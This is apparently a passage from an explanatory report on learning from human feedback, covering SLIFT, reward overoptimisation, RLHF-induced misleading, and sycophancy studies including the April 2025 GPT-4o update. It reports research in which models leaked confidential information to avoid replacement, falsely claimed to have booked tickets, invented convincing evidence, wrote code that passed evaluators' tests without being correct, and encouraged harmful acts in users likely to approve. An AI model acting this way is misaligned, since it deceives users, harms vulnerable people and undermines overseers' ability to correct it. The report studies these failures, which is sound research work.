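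The test could also block a mistaken correction. If a user insists that astronauts have seen the Great Wall of China from the Moon, no valid answer can satisfy that claim, so the model should discard it. But a model that makes the same mistake could classify the false correction as a requirement.

SLIFT then trains two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The *Generalist* learns requirements as default behaviour. It uses self-distillation from follow-up messages, as in the earlier section on corrections in words, but the teacher sees only the requirements, not the whole message. At each token, training minimises:

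KL(Generalist ‖ teacher) + 0.5 × KL(Generalist ‖ original model)

The second term limits the change. If the teacher gives "cannot" a probability of 90 per cent and the original model gives it 30 per cent, with "can" the only alternative, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives "cannot" 77 per cent. This limit applies to the corrected answers, while C3PO's applies to a separate set of unrelated prompts.

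The *Specialist* handles refinements by reading the request and the Generalist's answer, then outputting either KEEP, or APPLY with a short instruction that the Generalist uses to revise the answer once. A refinement counts in training only if something in the request or the answer makes it relevant, not merely because one user asked for it. In one test, a user asked for an email requesting a manager's feedback on a dashboard. The Generalist's draft met every request, and the Specialist suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points so that a busy manager could scan it.

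### What SLIFT improved

Li, Pan and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 messages from real conversations. Qwen3-8B classified 19 per cent of the points in these messages as requirements, 43 per cent as refinements and 38 per cent as supporting no update. A method that trains on whole messages may therefore learn mostly from material that shouldn't change the model's default behaviour.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | IFEval, Ministral3-14B | AlpacaEval, Ministral3-14B |
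|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Imitating revised answers | 81.8 | 43.4 | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 43.8 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| Hindsight training on whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

SLIFT improved both models at following instructions (IFEval) and answering general requests (AlpacaEval), and their scores on a knowledge test barely changed. All three methods that used whole messages made the models worse. But Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported small gains from whole-message hindsight training on Qwen3-8B with other conversations, so the failure may depend on the data or the settings. Li, Pan and colleagues also ran imitation and DPO at 25 times the Generalist's learning rate, which weakens the comparison with SLIFT.

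With simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on another set of tasks from 49.2 to 55.9. An AI judge rated 97 per cent of the simulated feedback fully usable, meaning it addressed the answer, identified a specific fault and suggested what to change. Only 50 per cent of the real feedback met that standard, so experiments with simulated users probably overstate what a developer could learn from real ones.

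The researchers then removed parts of SLIFT to see which ones mattered. These are the results for Ministral3-14B:

| Version | Simulated-user tasks | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Messages not split into points | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Points classified without the original request | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| Requirements and refinements both in the Generalist | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
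| No Specialist | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist trained without KEEP examples | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Classifying points without seeing the original request is bound to cause errors. For example, "Keep it under fifty words" is a requirement if the user asked for that limit at the start, and a refinement otherwise.

Removing the KEEP examples, which train the Specialist to leave an answer alone, caused the largest loss. Without them, the IFEval score fell to about 8 points below that of the untrained model, and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. With them, the full system edited 13 per cent of Ministral's answers on IFEval and none on the knowledge test.

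Most of these tests of SLIFT measure the general quality of answers. Unlike the tests by Stephan and colleagues, they don't count how often the model applied a change to a request it didn't suit. The sorting was also imperfect. When another AI model checked 500 points from real conversations that had been labelled as requirements, it gave 84 per cent the same label and classed 9 per cent as optional, so some personal wishes would still enter the trained model's default behaviour.

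### Corrections that don't carry over or don't last

A correction can also fail to carry over to related questions. If a model is corrected for writing that astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon, it might learn to write "cannot" in that sentence, yet still name the wall when asked which structures they can see from there.

Li, Wichers and colleagues found that training on conversations carried over only partly to more complex tasks. They fine-tuned two Qwen models with 32 billion weights on short conversations that showed good behaviour and the reasoning behind it. They then put each model in charge of a simulated company's email, where it came across evidence that it might be replaced and had the chance to prevent this through harmful action, such as leaking confidential information. Before fine-tuning, the two models took such action in 68 and 54 per cent of tests. Fine-tuning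 reduced this to 48 and 14 per cent, and training on documents that explained the intended principles before the fine-tuning reduced it to 5 and 7 per cent.

More examples narrowed the gap, and with 80,000 conversations, the most the researchers tried, one model came close to zero without the documents. Models trained on bare rules also sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. For one model, explaining the reasons behind the rules cut this from 20 to 2 per cent, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12 per cent. A correction that includes a reason might likewise carry over better than a one-word edit, though these experiments didn't test corrections.

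OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model similar to o4-mini on documents about well-behaved AI systems didn't improve its behaviour in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. Documents about misbehaving systems made its behaviour worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

Corrections could fade for the same reason. Later training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on new data, which may not mention the Great Wall. A KL penalty gives some protection if the reference model has already learned the correction, and developers can also mix old corrections into the new data. SLIFT's score with simulated users rose from 49.2 to 53.1 after one round of training and to 54.9 after a second. The second round therefore didn't undo the overall gain, but an average can't show whether particular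 corrections from the first round survived.

### When trainers disagree about the correction

Suppose 60 per cent of trainers want a short version of an answer and 40 per cent want a long one. This disagreement can produce quite different models, depending on the training method. The figures below are calculations, not experimental results.

| Training | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the trainers' edits | 60% | 0% | 40% |
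| Reward model trained on short–long comparisons | 98% | – | 2% |
| Hindsight training with fixed teachers | 27% | 61% | 12% |

Imitation loss is lowest when the model reproduces the trainers' split between short and long answers. A model trained on comparisons gives the answer the majority prefers almost every time, as in the earlier section on preferences. That calculation uses a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives short and long answers equal probability.

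For hindsight training, suppose that each teacher gives its own trainer's preferred length a probability of 70 per cent, the opposite length 1 per cent and a medium answer 29 per cent. Minimising the average KL divergence from the policy to the teachers multiplies the teachers' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its share of trainers. An answer to which one teacher gives a probability near zero therefore becomes unlikely, and the medium answer becomes the most likely, although no trainer asked for it. That may be a reasonable compromise about length, but if the trainers disagree about whether the wall is visible from the Moon, the same method could produce the vague claim that it "may be visible in good conditions".

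Some corrections seem to conflict but apply to different situations. One trainer may want short work emails and another long letters to relatives, and the model can satisfy both if the prompt shows which kind of message it is writing. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate adapter on each of two pieces of feedback, then added the adapters' weights together. Across ten such pairs, the model followed both pieces about as well as it followed each alone. Adding weights can't reconcile instructions that contradict each other in the same situation.

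Even one person's feedback can conflict over time. Hwang and colleagues found a running list of preferences less reliable than separate lists, though not for every model. In their flight-choice experiment, using the running list instead lowered Gemma4-4B's accuracy by 5 percentage points but raised Qwen3.5-4B's by 0.8.

### When a narrow reward changes unrelated answers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a reward meant for one setting affected others. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company later traced this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as elsewhere.

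Models can raise their scores by exploiting any feature that a reward favours. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt called for that personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt, from a much lower starting point.

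Some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and OpenAI suggests that the habit grew because developers then included model-written answers in the data for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI bases its explanation on the timing and pattern of the mentions, not on an experiment that trained the same model without the reward. It also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human judgements.

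In a controlled experiment, training models to use a warmer tone had a more serious side effect, making their answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had 3,667 answers from real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. After supervised fine-tuning on the rewrites, five models gave wrong answers to questions on facts, medicine and conspiracy theories 7.4 percentage points more often on average. When the question included a user's false belief, the increase was 11 points.

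Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the errors. A broad loss of ability doesn't explain them either, since the warm models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. The study used example answers rather than rewards, but it shows that a change of tone can affect accuracy even when the training data is meant to keep the content the same.

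Developers can't reliably predict such effects from the wording of what they teach. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, then tested each resulting version on 66 values. They measured the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. If a model went from acting on a value in 60 per cent of cases to 80 per cent, it scored 0.5, because training had closed half the gap to 100 per cent. If the rate fell, the score was the fraction of the original rate lost, with a minus sign.

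The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted how much they affected one another, with a correlation of only 0.05, so a developer could not foresee the side effects by reading the list. Comparing the network's internal activity when it followed or opposed each value predicted the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

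## Why can training on approval fail to improve answers?

Feedback training makes high-scoring answers more likely, which improves answers only if better ones get higher scores. A trainer judges an answer, the developer records the judgement as a label, a reward model learns to predict the labels, and training moves the policy towards high scores. Approval is therefore a *proxy*, or stand-in, for quality, and each of these steps can add errors.

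| Step | What can go wrong | In the Great Wall request |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer's judgement | The trainer can't tell which answer is better, or likes it for another reason | A trainer who believes the story about the Moon approves of the false answer |
| The recorded label | The label leaves out the reason | A thumbs-down on the true answer could mean "wrong", "rude" or "too long" |
| The reward model's score | The model relies on something that merely accompanies approval | Longer answers score higher, true or not |
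| The policy | Training finds answers that score well for the wrong reason | The model pads its answers |

### Errors on the way to a score

People make some of these mistakes because they are short of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the judgments careful experts would make without a time limit from those ordinary evaluators make under one. The paper cites earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or in agreement with them.

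An approval label records little of what the trainer thought. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI*, argues that this could train a model to express less uncertainty than it has. Users may give a thumbs-down to both a false answer and an honest "I'm not sure", and the two look the same in training. A model could avoid the thumbs-down for admitting uncertainty by sounding certain, without making fewer mistakes. Parris offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

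Suppose trainers pick the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time, and the reward model predicts the trainers' choice 75 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reward model picks the better answer only 65 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). Collecting more comparisons can reduce random errors, which partly cancel out, but not errors that most trainers share. A reward model that predicted trainers perfectly would reproduce those shared errors.

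### Too much of a good score

The last two steps are the easiest to study because a computer can carry out both. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how answer quality changes as a policy's score keeps rising. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced the human trainers with a reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had 6 billion weights, and treated its score as the *true reward*. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, as proxies. They then either selected answers with high proxy scores or trained a policy to produce them, and checked the true reward along the way.

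One of their two methods was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the answers that come out follow different probabilities. Their KL divergence from the original policy is:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

With *d* for the square root of this divergence, the true reward closely followed the curve:

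true reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here *a* is the rate at which the true reward first rises, and *b* determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the true reward peaks at a²/(4b). Beyond this peak, the true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. At twice the peak's distance, the gain is gone, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than the original policy's.

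With invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, the peak is at a *d* of 2, or about 150 samples:

| Samples (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, d × (a − b × log d), which peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much farther from its starting point for the same gain. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large or needlessly small for another.

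Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. A larger policy gained less because it started from better answers, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty, which sets how far the best policy moves from the reference model, worked like stopping training early. At any distance, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend heavily on their settings.

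### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus unrelated noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with high scores then selects for both true reward and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, each extra point of score adds two-thirds of a point of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall.

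Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were better in every comparison the reward model learned from. Nothing in those comparisons would teach it to give a five-page answer to a simple question a lower score, so training would push the policy towards five pages.

The experiment can't show what happens when trainers are wrong, because it treated the large reward model's score as the true measure of quality. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If that reward model shared a weakness with the people whose choices it was trained on, exploiting the weakness would have counted as an improvement.

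Researchers have since found a similar rise and fall in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their own work fills a gap that Gao and colleagues left, by relating the size of the peak to the number of comparisons. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to:

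√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. It follows that a developer who wants to make good use of one more unit of KL divergence needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

To test this, the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true reward, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then recorded the highest true reward each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0 per cent, and a straight line for 57.1 per cent. Returns diminish quickly on either curve; going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons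 raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues also added random disagreement that reversed a third of the labels, mostly where the two answers were close in quality. The peak still grew in much the same way. This is encouraging if trainers are careless, but not if they are all wrong in the same direction. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human judges. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

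### Length, confidence and other false cues

A reward model can also score ordinary answers incorrectly. Informative answers tend to be long, so the model may reward length itself. Suppose it adds 0.3 points for each sentence and subtracts 1 for a falsehood. A true answer of two sentences scores 0.6, and a false one of six sentences scores 0.8. The policy can therefore offset the penalty for a falsehood by writing more.

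Gao and colleagues saw policies trained in the InstructGPT setting give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and others in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers. The English reward model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2025 still often chose a wrong answer when it was longer than the correct one. Their multilingual model did so much less often, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

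A person who can't check a claim may judge it by how firmly the answer states it, so confidence can mislead the trainer before any reward model is involved. Parris cites earlier research by Kadavath and others in which feedback training tended to make a model's confidence a less reliable sign that it was right. Formatting could act in the same way as length. If the answers that annotators liked used headings and bullet points, a reward model might reward the bullet points, and the policy would then use them even where they don't suit the text, such as in a condolence letter.

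### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether feedback training can lead people, and not only reward models, to approve wrong answers. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

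For the questions, the researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

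The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students. The readers had three minutes for each question and the students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which answers came from the trained model.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
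|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In the question task, the original model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which exposed its wrong answers. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. When the researchers trained on correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people much less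 often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions had become unanswerable. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the passages at all, so they couldn't distinguish a correct argument from a persuasive one. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

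Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with the general reward model. They restored the passages, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they replicated the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50 per cent, the level of random guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, the model learned little.

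According to the critics, Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as part of a realistic test, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help, and the published paper didn't mention that passages were missing. The critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. So the original figures are a poor estimate of how much ordinary feedback training misleads people. Still, the two experiments together give good evidence that the outcome depends on whether answers can be checked during training. The same kind of reward produced empty persuasion when the passage was missing and real improvement when it was available.

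### Users who approve of bad advice

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and think the risk is greater when the feedback comes from users than from hired annotators. Carroll had already helped to lead an experiment on that case. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. They used repeated rounds of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, the method for single verdicts described earlier. Other language models played the users in four situations:

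- A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approves of encouragement.
- A user asks for a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and is in a better mood afterwards if they do it.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion, and approves of agreement.

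Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The booking assistant learned to claim that it had booked the ticket, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In the political chats, the model came to agree with even the most extreme views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights also behaved worse after this training.

Many real users would object to such harmful encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. The model learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with the others. This is possible because a policy's probabilities for answers depend on the conversation, so training can make a harmful answer more likely where there are signs that the user will approve, without making it more likely elsewhere. An average over all users would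 barely show the change. The model trained on the mixed population did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

An annotator is harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases annotators in general.

The experiment shows what training does once such approval exists, but not how common it is. The researchers wrote the rules for how users would react, and they call the third situation unrealistic. Williams and colleagues had no real users, partly because the experiment would have been hard to justify ethically. They also tried to filter out harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it talked users out of travelling instead. (A later section deals with remedies.)

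### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the updated model as overly flattering or agreeable. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

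OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it also included fresher data and altered how the model used memory from earlier conversations. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the new reward probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

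Changes that are harmless on their own can together make training favour flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.5 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. The honest answer still leads by 0.3 after any one change and by 0.1 after any two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.1.

The checks before release gave mixed results. The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, including those of its behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, and later called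 this the wrong decision.

The trial couldn't have settled the question because, like the new reward, it measured whether users approved. If users approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in such a trial even if its answers are no better.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. This reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday, the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

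OpenAI's account of this case is more cautious than the common claim that thumbs-ups made the chatbot sycophantic. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that each of the changes may have contributed. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It didn't report in either account how much weight the new reward had or how the model behaved without it, so readers can't work out how much the reward contributed.

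### How people rate advice that takes their side

OpenAI's trial did not show why users liked the new model or whether its answers harmed them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examined both questions using advice about personal conflicts.

Researchers measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48 per cent more often than people. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. When users described harmful acts, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature, the models endorsed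 the acts 47 per cent of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot, which either took their side or didn't.

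| Effect of a reply that takes the user's side | First imagined test | Second imagined test | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but still clear after a single conversation. It made no difference whether the reply was warm or neutral, or whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI system. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that the effects arose partly because replies that took the user's side were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

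Even so, participants rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Training on their ratings would have favoured the advice that made them less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little commercial reason to reduce sycophancy.

The study didn't train a model on these ratings, and it measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. It also treats the forum's verdict as correct, although thousands of strangers can be wrong when they have read only one side of a quarrel. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to keep their position. The main point depends less on who was at fault. People gave higher ratings to whichever advice supported them, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether they deserved the support.

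### When approval is a good guide

Approval can still be a useful training signal. Most people who give a thumbs-down have a reason, and OpenAI described the signal as often useful even after withdrawing the update. In the InstructGPT project, feedback training roughly halved the rate at which the model invented information on tasks where contractors could check the answer against a text in front of them. That is better evidence of improvement than a rise in approval, which might only mean that the model had learned to please. The gain from 49 to 72 per cent that Chandna and colleagues found is stronger evidence still, because correctness was judged against known answers rather than by opinion. The reward model behind that gain had learned from ordinary users' preferences about quite different conversations on Chatbot Arena.

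Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 theoretical result by Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy reward no policy can exploit must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. No group of trainers meets that standard, but a developer needs only a proxy that correctly ranks the answers the policy is likely to give during training.

Training on approval can realistically improve answers when trainers can check what they are judging. With an encyclopedia and a few minutes, most people would reject the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Under time pressure, they would be more likely to judge the sentence by how it sounds. It also helps if the policy's answers stay close to those that trainers have seen. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model on fresh answers at *k* points along the way would add b × d × log k to the final true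 reward, under assumptions that they admit are simplified. But retraining corrects only the reward model, so if trainers prefer flattery, fresh comparisons will record that preference again.

The timing of the rating also matters. The simulated traveller approved of the booking assistant because they rated it before the trip, and would have rated it very differently at the airport. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help when a bad answer eventually has consequences the user notices. It would help less with advice about a quarrel, because someone who is told they were right, and never apologises, may remain satisfied with the advice for years.

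## Does human feedback cause sycophancy?

Sycophancy means agreeing with, deferring to or praising a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The usual explanation is that people like agreement, so a model trained on their feedback learns to agree. Evidence supports parts of this explanation, but models also defer to users before any feedback training, and some become more sycophantic in training that involves no human judgements.

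### When agreement is sycophantic

Counting how often a model agrees with users is a poor measure of sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. Suppose 100 users each make a claim and 80 of them are right. One model agrees with all 80 and with 5 of the 20 who are wrong, while a second agrees with only 60 of the users who are right but with all 20 who are wrong. The first model agrees more often, 85 times to 80, but the second endorses four times as many errors.

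In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) give the user's claim a label, such as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, before judging the answer. Matters of faith and personal experience have their own labels, so the grader doesn't have to call them true or false. An AI grader then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader marks the answer as *inappropriate agreement* if the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92 per cent of 299 answers.

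Sycophancy takes several forms, and three of them matter most here:

| Kind | What the user does | A sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to a claim | Says in the request that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | Writes the sentence as if this were true |
| Capitulation | Replies "I don't think that's right" to a correct answer | Apologises and drops the correct answer |
| Unearned praise | Shows the model a weak draft and says "I wrote this" | Calls the draft excellent |

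### What annotators rewarded

Much of the case against human feedback comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found all three kinds of sycophancy in five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants also commented more favourably on poems and arguments that the user claimed to have written. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date, but the researchers also looked for a cause in the human judgements used to train such assistants.

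They took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected and had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of that feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if the two are equal. Each α measures how much its feature matters when the others stay the same. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data.

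No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. The crowdworkers also favored truthful answers, and the two qualities conflict only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared truthful answers with persuasive false ones, each chosen as the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.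 They were judging answers to someone else's message, so a liking for being agreed with can't explain their mistakes. They must have shared the misconception or found the false answer convincing.

Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced deference to users' suggestions and repetition of their mistakes. But repetition of users' mistakes and biased praise both increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too. They also point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but it remained after training with this one.

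### How optimisation can amplify agreement

A mathematical account of when training makes a model more sycophantic comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. It starts from the formula for the best policy in the earlier section on comparisons, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r / β). (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.) For a prompt in which the user believes something false, the argument goes as follows:

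1. Divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. In the reference model, the agreeing answers have a combined probability of *p*.
2. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r / β) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among the corrections.
3. The best policy then agrees with the user with probability p × m₁ / [p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀].
4. This is greater than *p* exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

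Because an exponential gives the highest scores far more weight than middling ones, training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-scoring answers. Average scores determine whether sycophancy increases only when β is large, meaning training is weak.

Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores 1. Nine in ten corrections are curt and score 0, while one in ten explains the error well and scores 3. The reference model agrees with the user half the time.

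| β | Probability of agreeing with the user |
|---|---|
| (reference model) | 50% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 15% |

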